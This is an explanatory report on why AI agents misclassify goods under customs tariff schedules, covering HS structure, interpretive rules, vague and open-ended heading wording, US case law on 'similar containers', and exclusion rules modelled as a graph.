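# Ambiguous and vague rule wording as a source of error for AI agents that apply tariff schedules and other codified rules

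## How tariff classification works and what an AI agent is asked to do

Tariff classification means finding the one category in a customs tariff that covers a given product. Each category has a numerical code, and the duty depends on the code. Tariffs are legal texts written in ordinary language, and ordinary words do not always mark where one category ends and the next begins. For example, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which classifies goods entering the United States, held in *Modification of NY N004103 and NY N041686* (2016) that tea bags containing 53 percent green tea with lemon peel, lemongrass and jasmine flowers are flavored tea, with a duty of 6.4 percent. In *The tariff classification of "Genmaicha Tea Bags (Roasted Brown Rice Green Tea)"* (2026), it classified a blend of 40 percent green tea and 60 percent roasted brown rice as a prepared cereal food, with a duty of 14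 percent, and gave no reasons. The wording of the tea category, "Tea, whether or not flavored", does not specify how much of another ingredient a tea can contain before it becomes a different product.

A person or an AI agent classifying a blend that falls between these two has to use judgment. An AI agent here is a language model that works in several steps and can use tools such as search before it answers. Agents make many mistakes at this task, and some of them come from wording like that of the tea category. Errors can also arise because the seller left out a fact about the product, the code has changed, a search missed the relevant rule, or the answer key was wrong. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how a tariff works.

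### The Harmonized System and national codes

*Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies* (Grainger, 2024) reports that more than 200 countries base their customs codes on the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of traded goods that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. The HS has 21 sections, which are divided into chapters. Each chapter has a two-digit code, each heading within it a four-digit code, and each subheading within a heading a six-digit code. The WCO normally revises the list every five years, but the current edition dates from 2022 and the next is due in 2028.

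Countries share these six digits and then add their own. In the United States, the next two digits identify the line that sets the duty rate, and the last two are used for trade statistics. The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which publishes the US tariff, describes the ten-digit categories as "non-legal". USITC's *The 2026 Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States (HTS) Item Count* (2026) gives 1,228 headings, 5,612 six-digit subheadings, 11,414 eight-digit subheadings and 19,738 ten-digit numbers. Most of the fine detail that an agent must get right at ten digits is therefore specific to the United States.

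Other countries subdivide HS codes in their own ways. In the *Customs Tariff* (2026) of the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA), the last digits for unroasted coffee separate certified organic beans from other beans. The European Union, in an example from Grainger, uses its ninth and tenth digits to separate tires for civil aircraft, which may enter free of duty, from other aircraft tires, which are charged 4.5 percent. National digits also change more often than the HS does. USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026) replaced the single US number for Brussels sprouts, 0704.20.0000, with one number for organic sprouts and another for all others, effective July 1, 2026. An agent that gave the old number on July 2 would have been wrong even if it had identified the product correctly. By then the US tariff had reached *2026 HTS Revision 11* (2026).

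The most immediate consequence of a code is the duty. Unroasted coffee enters the European Union free while roasted coffee is charged 7.5 percent, so one processing step changes what the importer owes. Grainger also lists rules of origin, quotas, excise and value-added tax, health controls and sanctions among the measures that use HS codes. Trade remedies, which are extra duties on dumped or subsidized goods, are not part of the tariff in the United States. According to an archived help page of the USITC, *Why can't I find my product when I search for the name?*, the Department of Commerce sets the rates and takes questions about which goods an order covers, while CBP keeps a public database with information on the rates. A correct code therefore determines only part of what an importer must pay and do. In its ruling on the rice tea, CBP warned that further duties under Chapter 99 of the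 US tariff might apply on top of the 14 percent, and that the product also came under food safety law.

### The General Rules of Interpretation

Six General Rules of Interpretation (GRI, or GIR in some papers) govern the choice of a code. Classifiers apply them in order. CBSA's *Customs Tariff 2022* (2022) contains the full text of the rules.

GRI 1 comes first and settles many cases alone. Classification follows "the terms of the headings and any relative Section or Chapter Notes", and the later rules apply only where the headings and notes do not require otherwise. Section and chapter titles have no legal force under GRI 1. For example, heading 8211 in the WCO's *Harmonized System* covers "Knives with cutting blades, serrated or not", without specifying the blade material. The title of Chapter 82 mentions base metal, but this does not exclude a kitchen knife with a ceramic blade. The knife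 is excluded by Note 1 to the chapter, which the USITC help page says removes articles with ceramic blades, so it belongs in Chapter 69, with ceramics.

GRI 2 widens the headings. A heading that names an article also covers the article unassembled, or unfinished if it already has the essential character of the finished article. A heading that names a material also covers mixtures of that material with others. A mixed product therefore often fits several headings, and GRI 3 determines which one applies.

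Under GRI 3(a), the heading with the most specific description prevails over more general ones, but it is not always obvious which heading is more specific. For example, the expert decision rules in *HSCODECOMP* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on tariff classification, place electric toothbrushes under domestic electromechanical appliances (8509) rather than toothbrushes (9603) on grounds of specificity. Many lay readers would expect the opposite. However, when two headings each describe only part of a composite product, or only some of the items in a retail set, they count as equally specific, even if one gives a fuller description.

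The classifier then moves to GRI 3(b), under which mixtures, composite goods and retail sets take the code of the material or component "which gives them their essential character". The GRI do not define essential character or rank a product's material against its function. Grainger recounts a US ruling from 2000 on a soft toy of the cartoon bird Tweety with an alarm clock sewn into it. US Customs found that its essential character was that of a toy, but a classifier who gave more weight to the clock's function could argue for classifying it as a clock.

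GRI 3(c) breaks any remaining tie in favor of the heading that comes last in numerical order among those that equally merit consideration. The rule is arbitrary, but it leaves no room for dispute once a classifier reaches it. If the electric toothbrush's two headings had still been tied at this point, the answer would have been 9603. Where a classifier stops can therefore change the code, and an agent that skips a rule or moves on too soon may reach a wrong result through steps that each look reasonable.

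GRI 4, which Grainger describes as rarely used, assigns goods that fit no heading to the heading for the goods they most resemble. GRI 5 covers fitted cases and packaging. For example, a camera case normally takes the code of the camera it comes with.

GRI 6 repeats the procedure below the heading, one level at a time, and allows comparison only between subheadings at the same level. The USITC help page gives the example of a purebred dog imported for breeding. A word search finds "Purebred breeding animals", but that phrase is under the heading for horses, asses, mules and hinnies and covers only those animals. No heading names dogs, so they fall in heading 0106, "other live animals", a residual heading for animals that the chapter's earlier headings do not name. Canada has a further rule that applies the GRI 6 method to its national digits, and the US tariff has its own additional rules.

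The six rules are meant to lead every product to exactly one code, but in boundary cases competent classifiers can defend more than one. According to the USITC help page, "classification often requires interpretation and judgment", and customs may reject an importer's reasonable classification.

### Legal notes, Explanatory Notes and rulings

Headings must be read with the section and chapter notes, which have the same legal force. Some notes define terms. For example, a note in the chapter on electrical machinery in USITC's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States Revision 2 (2026)* defines "smart cards" as cards with embedded integrated circuits and no other active or passive circuit elements. Other notes include goods in a chapter or exclude them, often naming the heading where the excluded goods belong. The legal handbook *The Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States and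 Tariff Classification* describes the US tariff as statutory law, though the statistical digits at the end of a code are not part of the legal text. CBP interprets the tariff, the Court of International Trade reviews CBP's decisions, and appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

The WCO also publishes Explanatory Notes, a long commentary on the headings. The similar name causes confusion, but *Harmonized System 2022*, a set of training slides (Mendel, 2021), stresses that these notes are not part of the HS. Customs officials still rely on them. In *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 3401-16-100029* (2024), CBP called them the official interpretation at the international level, though without legal force, and used them to decide whether ceramic knives count as tableware. The Explanatory Note on ceramic tableware does not mention knives, but the one on plastic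 tableware does, so CBP reasoned by analogy from plastic to ceramic.

Rulings are a customs authority's written decisions on particular products. CBP publishes its rulings in a database called CROSS. A ruling applies the tariff to stated facts and covers only those facts. It cannot override a heading or a legal note, and CBP can modify or revoke it. The flavored tea decision illustrates this order of precedence. Three earlier rulings, the oldest from 2001, had placed such blends in heading 2101, among preparations with a basis of tea. Starbucks, the importer in two of the cases, asked for reconsideration. Note 1(c) to Chapter 21 excludes flavored tea from that chapter, so the classification depended on whether the blends were flavored tea. The Explanatory Notes, which have no legal force, describe tea with added parts of aromatic plants or fruits as flavored. CBP followed them in interpreting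 the binding note, revoked one ruling and modified the other two. For fifteen years, a search for green tea with lemongrass would have returned an official classification that CBP no longer accepts.

### One product from description to ten digits

Most classification is less contentious than this. One example is a retail box of 20 tea bags holding 40 grams of unflavored green tea with no organic certificate. The US lines below come from Base's *HTS 0902 Tea, whether or not flavored* (2026), a commercial website's copy of the tariff.

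| Digits | Code | Wording | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 09 | Chapter for coffee, tea and spices | A guide only, since titles have no legal force |
| 4 | 0902 | Tea, whether or not flavored | The leaves come from the tea plant |
| 6 | 0902.10 | Green tea (not fermented), in immediate packings not exceeding 3 kg | Unfermented leaf, 40-gram box |
| 8 | 0902.10.90 | Other | No flavoring |
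| 10 | 0902.10.90.50 | Other | No organic certificate |

The classifier needs only GRI 1, GRI 6 and the notes. The word "Other" appears twice with different meanings. At eight digits it means unflavored, because the line before it covers flavored tea, and at ten digits it means not certified organic. The tea enters free of duty. If it were flavored, it would fall under 0902.10.10, and the duty would be 6.4 percent. Organic certification would change only the last two digits of its code, not the duty.

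### What the agent does

An AI agent has to work down the schedule in the same way, usually from worse information. Lan and colleagues took 632 products from a large online marketplace and gave the agents each product's title, attributes, marketplace category and price, and in some tests a picture. One listing, for a handheld game console, includes the battery capacity, the number of games (more than 15,000), the lack of lighted joysticks and a measurement unit of "100000015". Hardly any of this affects the tariff code, and the listing doesn't indicate which details do.

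The agent must first extract the facts that affect classification: material, function, degree of processing, and whether the product is a whole article or a part. It can then search the web, the tariff text and CROSS. The human experts who wrote the answer key for Lan and colleagues worked similarly. They first looked for a ruling on a comparable product. If they found one, they checked its code against the current tariff; if not, they worked through the interpretive rules. An agent that copies this procedure has to recognize outdated rulings, because CROSS keeps revoked rulings alongside valid ones. It also has to check whether a ruling on a similar product depends on a fact the new product lacks.

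In many systems the model decides for itself what to look up next. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Chinese tariff that follows a fixed sequence instead. The system extracts the product's attributes, retrieves about forty candidate headings, and cuts these to about ten by comparing the product with the heading text alone. Only then does it load the section and chapter notes, which can eliminate a heading that looked strong, and reduce the list to three. It then resolves the subheading and gives a scored answer that quotes the notes it relied on. It narrows the headings before loading the notes because the notes are long and the model can apply a note only if the relevant text has been loaded.

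The agent outputs a code and the reasons for it, and either can be wrong without the other. Zhang and colleagues observe that because codes are plain strings of digits, a model without access to the real tariff will readily produce one that does not exist. They also point out that a model can give the right code by accident while citing a rule that does not support it.

The usual measure, exact-match accuracy, looks only at the code. At *n* digits it is the share of products for which the agent's first *n* digits are identical to those in the answer key:

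accuracy at *n* digits = products with all first *n* digits correct ÷ all products

Researchers compute accuracy at two, four, six and ten digits, and sometimes at eight. Suppose the key for the plain green tea is 0902.10.90.50 and an agent answers 0902.10.10.50 because it mistook the tea for flavored. The answer is correct at two, four and six digits but wrong at eight and ten, even though its last two digits match the key. Because a correct answer at each level must also match all the earlier digits, accuracy cannot rise as digits are added. The best agent that Lan and colleagues tested, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, fell from 82 percent at two digits to under 47 percent at ten. Dividing the accuracy at one level by the accuracy at the previous level shows how often an agent that was right so far stayed right.

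Exact match is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it is crude. An agent that classified the rice tea under heading 0902 would score zero at every level, the same as an agent that chose a code for an unrelated product. The score does not distinguish a defensible reading of an unclear heading from an invented code, or an error that costs the importer money from one that only distorts the statistics. Finding out why agents disagree with the answer key requires other methods.

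### Unclear rules and missing facts

A rule can be unclear in several ways, which call for different remedies. It is ambiguous if its wording has two or more distinct readings. For example, "tea" can mean the leaf of the tea plant or any herbal infusion. A drafter can remove an ambiguity by choosing one reading, as the Explanatory Notes do by excluding herbal "teas" from the heading for tea.

A wording is vague when it has one reading but no sharp limit. "Flavored" tea, for example, is tea with something added for taste. Tea with a little lemon peel clearly qualifies, but it is unclear how much peel can be added before the product is no longer flavored tea. A percentage threshold would settle this, though it would produce some odd results for products just above or below it.

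An open-ended list gives examples without naming everything covered. Heading 1902 covers pasta "such as spaghetti, macaroni, noodles, lasagna, gnocchi, ravioli, cannelloni". Orzo is not on the list but is plainly pasta. In *The tariff classification of household ceramic knives from Japan* (2004), CBP likewise treated the goods listed after "such as" in an Explanatory Note as "mere examples". The reader has to infer what the examples have in common, which is harder when the list ends in "similar", a word that importers have contested in court. Lan and colleagues count open-ended examples as a form of vague boundary. Such examples often appear with vague terms, but they give the reader something to compare a product with, unlike a vague term alone.

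The ceramic knife illustrates an unstated condition, a requirement that applies to a provision but is written elsewhere or only implied by the structure. Heading 8211 does not mention blade material, but a note at the start of the chapter excludes ceramic. The note is clear, so an agent that puts the knife in 8211 has probably missed the note or failed to apply it, and being better at interpreting vague wording would not have helped.

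A missing product fact differs from all four. Suppose a listing offers "unflavored green tea, bulk bag" and gives no weight. The tariff divides such tea precisely, at 3 kilograms, but the agent still cannot choose between 0902.10 and 0902.20. Clearer wording would not help, because the agent needs the weight, which the seller could supply in one message.

One way to test a disputed answer is therefore to add the missing facts and see whether the disagreement goes away. It would for the bulk tea. For the rice tea, CBP already knew the composition to the percentage point and the roasting temperature to within twenty degrees, and a reader with only the words of the two headings could still argue for either. Real listings often combine missing facts with ambiguous wording, since a seller who does not know that a tariff depends on some property has no reason to mention it. An agent that guesses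 0902.10 for a five-kilogram bag without knowing its weight has not misread a rule, yet exact-match scoring counts the answer as wrong, just as it does when an agent puts the ceramic knife in heading 8211.

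## Open-ended lists and vague terms in tariff law

A tariff must have a code for every product that crosses the border, including products that did not exist when the tariff was written. Many headings therefore name a few goods and cover the rest with a general phrase. These phrases affect a category in different ways, even though they look interchangeable.

"Such as" and "for example" illustrate a general term already in the heading, so heading 1902 would still cover pasta without its examples. "Similar" and "the like" depend on the goods named before them, and a heading for "similar containers" with no list before it would have no meaning. "Including" is harder to predict, because it sometimes illustrates a term and sometimes extends it. In the USITC text of the US tariff, heading 4201 covers saddlery and harness for any animal, including "muzzles, saddle cloths, saddle bags, dog coats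 and the like". Few people would describe a dog coat as harness, so "including" must extend the heading here. "And the like" extends it again to whatever resembles the named goods, which might cover dog boots.

Removing the examples from heading 1902 would make the heading harder for an agent to apply, although Lan and colleagues treat "for example" and "such as" as sources of unclear boundaries.

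They also used a language model to look for overlap between categories. The model converted the titles and notes of the chapters and sections into numerical vectors, which they plotted in two dimensions. Many chapters landed nearer to the center of a neighboring section than to the center of their own. Adjacent parts of the tariff evidently share vocabulary, which could mislead a search tool, but shared vocabulary is weak evidence of an unclear boundary. For example, the two subheadings for green tea have almost identical wording, but a limit of 3 kilograms separates them exactly.

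### Three readings of a list

A reader can interpret a general term with a list of examples in at least three ways. The category may cover only the named goods, the named goods and others of the same kind, or everything the general term describes, whether or not it resembles the examples.

Heading 8536 shows the difference. The current WCO text describes electrical apparatus "for switching or protecting electrical circuits" or "for making connections to or ...". The examples in brackets include "switches, relays, fuses, surge suppressors", plugs, sockets and a few other parts, but not automatic circuit breakers, which cut the current when a circuit is overloaded.

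| Product | Only the named goods | Goods of the same kind | Everything under the general term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Automatic circuit breaker | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Electric soldering iron | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The table includes the soldering iron because, under a literal reading, it counts as electrical apparatus for making connections in circuits. But it is a tool, while the named goods are components that stay in the circuit.

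The structure of the tariff shows that the bracketed list in heading 8536 is not exhaustive. Subheading 8536.20 covers automatic circuit breakers, and a subheading can only divide up goods that its heading already covers. An agent misreads the list if it compares a circuit breaker with the bracketed words, finds no match and moves to heading 8543, which covers electrical apparatus not specified elsewhere. It could have discovered the mistake by checking the subheadings of 8536.

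Choosing between the other two readings is harder. The words "for example" support the widest one, since examples do not normally limit the term they illustrate. But that reading would include soldering irons, and most readers would use the examples to work out which kind of "making connections" the drafters meant. The choice has no practical effect for soldering irons, because heading 8515 names them and would prevail under GRI 3(a), but it could matter for a new device that no other heading names. The heading being interpreted also has a limit of 1,000 volts, so a 1,200-volt switch falls outside it on any reading.

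The word "similar" in heading 4202 is workable only if it extends the heading to some, but not all, containers beyond the named goods. Limiting the heading to the named goods would make the word pointless, and extending it to every container would include even oil drums. The dispute is then about what the named goods have in common.

### Core, penumbra and open texture

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of such disputes in "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals" (1958). He imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is debatable whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. He argued that whoever has to decide a case in the penumbra cannot do so by logic alone.

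In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained why drafters cannot avoid vagueness. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, for example, an electric toy car forces a choice between quiet and children's enjoyment that the drafters never faced. Hart thought rules of interpretation could reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

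Hart borrowed the term "open texture" from the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced it in "Verifiability" (1945), an essay about empirical concepts rather than law. Waismann described open texture as the "possibility of vagueness". The word "gold", for example, is not vague in ordinary use, and chemists have tests for gold. But if a substance passed every known test and also gave off a new kind of radiation, existing usage would not determine whether it was gold. Waismann argued that more exact rules can cure the vagueness of a word like "pink", but that no definition can exclude every doubt an unforeseen case might raise.

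A new product can make an old tariff term doubtful, as seems to have happened with "camera cases" in heading 4202. The term was clear enough as long as people took a camera out of its case to use it. But GoPro sells waterproof housings with buttons that work the camera inside, so people film through them. Customs classified housings imported in 2018 and 2019 under heading 4202, at a duty of 20 percent. GoPro argued before the Court of International Trade that they were camera parts, which enter duty-free, or alternatively articles of plastic, at 5.3 percent. A camera case also features in one of the agent errors that Lan and colleagues reproduce.

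Definitions only partly resolve vague terms. A US note to Chapter 42 in the USITC text defines "travel, sports and similar bags" as goods of a kind designed for carrying clothing and personal effects during travel. It explicitly includes backpacks and shopping bags, but it excludes camera cases, bottle cases "and similar containers", so a reader trying to find out what "similar" means meets the same word again. Numerical limits work better, but only for measurable properties.

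Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that even the core cases were less certain than Hart claimed. In a 1958 reply to Hart, he asked whether the park rule would forbid local patriots from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, so if the memorial is allowed, the rule's purpose matters even in plain cases. For an agent, this would mean that finding a product's name in a heading does not always settle its classification.

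### Why drafters leave lists open

Vague wording is often deliberate. A closed list is easier to apply, but it misses new products, and the HS normally changes only every five years. If heading 4202 were closed, a new type of case would fall into whatever residual heading matched its material. Customs could then charge different duties on two cases sold for the same purpose because only one existed when the list was drafted. Importers would also have a reason to design or name their goods to keep them off the list.

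Hart made a similar point about rules in general. Drafters who try to settle everything in advance will decide some cases blindly, so it can be better to leave those cases to officials who will know the facts. But when drafters write "similar containers", they leave part of the decision to customs officers and courts, whose answers appear in rulings and judgments, not in the heading. An agent that has only the tariff text will therefore run into trouble with vague terms, even when drafters chose them carefully.

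This argument is a good defense of "similar containers" but a weaker one of "flavored" tea, because defining "flavored" by a percentage threshold would not exclude any future product.

### Ejusdem generis and "similar containers"

US courts interpret words like "similar" using the canon ejusdem generis, Latin for "of the same kind". Under this canon, general words that follow a list of specific things cover only things of the same kind. In customs cases, a court first identifies the essential characteristics or purposes that the named goods have in common, then asks whether the imported product shares them.

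The open-ended list in tariff heading 4202 has repeatedly led to litigation. The heading now names 29 kinds of container, including trunks, holsters, wallets, tobacco pouches and cutlery cases, and uses the phrase "similar containers" twice.

The Federal Circuit's *Totes, Incorporated v. the United States* (1995) concerned a nylon case for organizing motor oil, tools and jumper cables in a car trunk. Customs classified it under heading 4202 as a "similar container", at a duty of 20 percent. Totes wanted it classified as a motor vehicle accessory, at 3.1 percent, and argued that the goods in heading 4202 are things people carry on their person or in a handbag. The court found that those goods share the broader purpose of organizing, storing, protecting and carrying various items, and that the trunk organizer, which had carrying straps, served the same purpose.

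The court also had to decide which of the two headings was more specific. It chose "containers", which have essentially one function, over "accessories", which can have many. An Explanatory Note supported this choice by giving tool bags as an example of goods that belong outside the vehicle section. The note introduces its examples with "e.g.", and the court read them as also covering containers similar to tool bags, so it used one open-ended list to help interpret another.

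Two years later the same court reached the opposite result for soft-sided vinyl coolers, in *SGI, Incorporated v. United States* (1997). The Court of International Trade had followed *Totes* and put the coolers in heading 4202, at 20 percent, because they store, protect and carry things. It added that cigarette cases and tobacco pouches, which the heading names, also hold things people consume. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that the test was whether food or beverages were involved and that none of the containers named in heading 4202 was for food or beverages. It moved the coolers to heading 3924, which covers plastic tableware, kitchenware and other household articles, at 3.4 percent. The Explanatory Note to that heading mentions luncheon boxes.

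The parties agreed on all the material facts, and both courts applied the same canon to the same list and the same cooler. The courts disagreed about how broadly to describe what the listed goods have in common. The listed goods can be described as goods for storing and carrying things, or more narrowly as goods for storing and carrying things other than food. A cooler fits the first description but not the second. The canon provides no way to choose between them, much as Hart would have predicted. This was a boundary case because no further fact about the cooler would have settled the matter.

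*Outer Circle Products v. United States* (2010) gave Fuller's argument some support. The goods were insulated wraps that zipped around plastic bottles and jugs. The Court of International Trade classified them as "bottle cases", which heading 4202 names, and the Federal Circuit reversed this decision too. It considered itself bound by *SGI*, under which the heading did not include containers for food or beverages, and it saw no factual difference between the wraps and the coolers. A reader with only the words of the heading would probably have agreed with the trial court.

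By then the test had become unclear, because some opinions listed the common purposes as organizing, storing, protecting "and" carrying, while others wrote "or". In the Federal Circuit's *Otter Products, LLC v. United States* (2016), a dispute over protective phone cases, the government argued that one of the four was enough. The court held that courts should consider the four together, and that a product need not have them all but would almost certainly not qualify with only one. The phone cases protected the phone, but they did not organize anything, since each held a single device, and they did not store the phone, since it remained in use. They also did not make the phone any easier to carry. Their main purpose conflicted with that of the named goods as well, because the phone worked fully while inside. The court classified them as articles of plastic, and the duty fell from 20 percent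 to 5.3 percent.

The *Otter* test gives more guidance than the word "similar", but it still requires judgment. In a later ruling, *Classification of various cases for cell phones and tablets*, CBP split a single product line, the Pelican Vault series, classifying the tablet case with articles of plastic and the phone case in heading 4202.

### The semicolon in heading 4202

The heading's grammar can also be misread. The heading ends with a requirement that the goods be made of leather, plastic sheeting, textile, vulcanized fiber or paperboard, or be mainly covered with these materials or with paper. In the WCO text, this requirement applies only to the goods listed after the semicolon that follows the first "similar containers", but a quick reader might apply it to the whole list. The Explanatory Note confirms the narrower reading, and CBP's predecessor, the Customs Service, followed the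 note in a ruling on tool and tackle boxes.

Heading 4202 can therefore cover a camera case of molded plastic, because camera cases come before the semicolon, but not a jewelry box of bare molded plastic, because jewelry boxes come after it and molded plastic is not sheeting. The classification of a product that the heading does not name can depend on which half of the list it resembles. The tool boxes were of molded plastic, so the Customs Service could put them in the heading only if they were similar to something in the first half. Before July 1992, it had held that tool boxes met this test. Under the Explanatory Note, only tool boxes shaped or fitted for particular tools now qualify.

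This wording is ambiguous rather than vague. The condition could apply to all of the list or only part of it, and the punctuation and the commentary support one reading. An agent can learn that reading once and apply it every time, which it cannot do with "similar". But it needs the heading's original punctuation, and a system that reduces headings to keywords or short summaries is likely to lose the semicolon.

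### Naming insulated bags

The drafters eventually added coolers to heading 4202 by name. In the 1997 USITC text, the second half of the heading goes straight from traveling bags to toiletry bags, while the current text lists "insulated food or beverage bags" between them. The process began with a USITC investigation in November 1999. *Proclamation 7515* (2001) then made the change in the United States, as part of bringing the US tariff into line with amendments to the HS. The Federal Register published it on December 26, 2001, and it took effect on January 10, 2002. On January 14, CBP stated in *Classification of Insulated Bags for Food or Beverages* (2002) that all such bags now belonged only in heading 4202.

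In that ruling, Customs already had to decide a borderline case under the new US subheadings, which divided insulated bags by whether the outer surface was textile. The bag had four outer panels of plastic-coated fabric and two of nylon. Customs applied the essential character test and chose plastic because the plastic panels made up most of the surface, were thicker and more rigid, and were the only ones visible when the bag was folded. The duty was 3.4 percent, the same rate the importer had won in *SGI* under a different code.

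In the current USITC text, the duty is 7 percent on insulated bags with a textile surface and 3.4 percent on the others, so the classification still matters to importers. According to *Duty decrease for insulated lunch bags*, CBP moved a type of lunch bag made partly of plastic sheeting and partly of textile from the higher rate to the lower one, effective February 25, 2025. The tariff amendment replaced a classification dispute over 16.6 percentage points of duty with one over 3.6, which is about as much as a more precise list can achieve.

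### What an agent needs besides the words

For an agent classifying a vinyl lunch cooler today, the current heading gives a clear answer at four digits, but a search may return a lot of older law that contradicts it. *SGI* puts such coolers in heading 3924. So does CBP's *Portable, Soft-Sided, Vinyl, Insulated Lunch Bags* (1998), which the commercial site Base marks as revoked. Three weeks later, in *Portable, Soft-Sided, Insulated Cooler Bags* (1998), CBP put textile coolers in heading 6307. Base does not mark that ruling as revoked, although the amendment has superseded it.

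A recent decision may interpret old tariff wording, so preferring the most recent authority would not solve the problem. *Outer Circle* was decided in 2010, eight years after the amendment, but the court applied the old wording because the goods arrived in June 1997. The 2016 *Otter* opinion quotes the amended heading, which lists insulated bags, but ten pages later it summarizes *Outer Circle* as finding that nothing in heading 4202 involves containing food or drink. In the GoPro case, the Court of International Trade cited the edition of the tariff in force when the goods were imported. An agent therefore needs the date of importation and, for each decision it finds, the date of the text that the court or customs authority was interpreting. If it gets these dates wrong, the resulting error comes from outdated law rather than vague wording.

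To classify goods that no heading names, the agent needs to know the shared purpose of the goods on the list. It cannot reliably infer this from the list. The Court of International Trade tried to do so for the coolers, with full argument from both sides, and the Federal Circuit reversed its decision. The agent has to find the four purposes in the case law and learn that courts weigh them together before it can know which product facts to look for, such as whether a phone still works inside its case.

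Published rulings fill only some of these gaps. The experts who wrote the answer key for Lan and colleagues very rarely found a related ruling, so an agent will have to apply the test itself for most marketplace goods. US case law also does not bind other countries that use the same six-digit wording.

The word "similar" appears again further down the US schedule. For luggage with a plastic outer surface, one eight-digit line covers trunks, suitcases, vanity cases "and similar containers", and another covers the rest. Within the second line, a ten-digit number covers attaché cases, briefcases "and similar containers". An agent classifying an unusual plastic case has to decide whether it is more like a suitcase or a briefcase. The general duty is 20 percent either way, but exact-match scoring at eight or ten digits would count the wrong choice as an error.

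## Exclusions, cross-references and unstated conditions

A classifier can understand every word of a heading and still choose the wrong code, because other parts of the tariff change what the heading covers. A child's umbrella made entirely of plastic seems to fit heading 3926, which covers other articles of plastics, but it belongs in Chapter 66 because Note 2 to Chapter 39 excludes umbrellas. That note, in the Swiss Federal Office for Customs and Border Security's *Plastics and articles thereof* (2022), lists 25 groups of goods that the chapter does not cover, including plastic handbags, imitation jewelry, clock cases, toys and brushes.

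### Conclusions that a later rule can defeat

Philosophers call a conclusion defeasible if it is reasonable on the information so far but a further fact or rule can overturn it. Hart brought the word into legal philosophy from property law in "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949). "Fish goes to Chapter 3" is a defeasible rule. It gives the right chapter for frozen salmon but the wrong one for canned salmon and sturgeon caviar, which both go to Chapter 16 (prepared meat and fish). A note to Chapter 3 excludes caviar and refers the reader to heading 1604.

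In a tariff schedule, an added rule can remove a conclusion that already followed, whereas in ordinary deductive logic an added premise never does. Caviar comes from fish, for example, but a note excludes it from Chapter 3, which covers fish. An agent therefore has to find a heading that fits the product and also look for any text that excludes the product from it. The second task is harder to finish, because a search that finds no exclusion may have missed one.

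### Exclusions as a graph

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HSGraphAgent*, put this structure into a form that an AI agent can follow step by step. They model the tariff as a graph:

G = (V, E_c, E_r)

V is the set of nodes, which are the sections, chapters, headings and subheadings. E_c is the set of containment edges, such as the one from Chapter 3 to heading 0302. E_r is the set of exclusion rules, and each rule is a triple:

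(v, φ, u)

This means that goods meeting condition φ must leave node v and go to node u. In the caviar example, v is Chapter 3, φ is "the product is caviar" and u is Chapter 16. A classification is a path from the top of the tariff down through the containment edges, and it is valid for a product *x* only if:

for every rule (v, φ, u) with v on the path, φ(*x*) is false

The codes v and u are exact, so any vagueness is in the condition φ. Some conditions in Note 2 to Chapter 39 are measurable. For example, a solution of certain plastics in a volatile solvent is classified under heading 3208 instead of Chapter 39 when the solvent exceeds 50 percent of the solution's weight. Other conditions are open-ended, such as the exclusion of "monopods, bipods, tripods and similar articles". A classifier could argue either way about whether a bendable plastic phone stand is a similar article.

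A third group of conditions do little more than name the destination heading. Note 2 excludes "imitation jewellery of heading 7117", so φ is roughly "the product belongs in u". To apply the exclusion to a plastic bracelet, an agent must first decide whether heading 7117 covers it. The note gives no test of its own for this, but it does establish that heading 7117 prevails if the bracelet also fits a heading to which the note applies.

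Exclusions can also have exceptions. In the Canada Border Services Agency (2026) text, a note to Section XI, which covers textiles, removes articles of human hair from the section, except for straining cloth of a kind used in oil presses, which remains a textile in heading 5911. The note also gives three possible headings for the excluded goods, from raw hair to wigs. Representing this faithfully takes three triples, each with its own condition, and the agent has to get the conditions that the note doesn't state from the wording of the three headings.

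Xia and colleagues have a language model decide whether φ is true. They instruct the model to redirect a product only when the description clearly triggers a listed rule, and to choose only from the listed destinations. This prevents the model from inventing a destination, but the model still has to decide whether a phone stand is similar to a tripod.

The way a system summarizes an exclusion can also cause errors. Xia and colleagues describe the fish rule as excluding "processed fish products" from Chapter 3. Smoking is a process, but smoked salmon stays in Chapter 3 because heading 0305 covers smoked fish. Chapter 16 covers only fish prepared in ways that Chapter 3 does not mention. An agent that relied on the shorter version could misclassify smoked salmon even though the tariff's own wording is clear.

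### Counting the exclusions

The graph also gives a rough picture of where exclusions occur.

| Level | Nodes | Containment edges per node | Exclusion edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 22 | 4.41 | 3.14 |
| Chapter | 97 | 12.67 | 5.53 |
| Heading | 1,231 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| Subheading | 5,615 | 2.13 | 0.00 |

Chapters have the most exclusions on average, but there are far more headings. Multiplying each average by the number of nodes gives about 6,100 exclusions, of which about 5,500 start from a heading. An agent that checked only the exclusions for sections and chapters would miss about nine in ten.

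These figures probably mix binding rules with commentary, because Xia and colleagues used the detailed explanatory texts in China's tariff schedule as well as the legal text. The HS has section, chapter and subheading notes but no separate notes for headings, although some headings contain their own exclusions and some chapter notes restrict a particular heading. A language model helped to extract the rules. The researchers then checked that the codes in each rule were valid, but this check would not reveal a badly copied condition.

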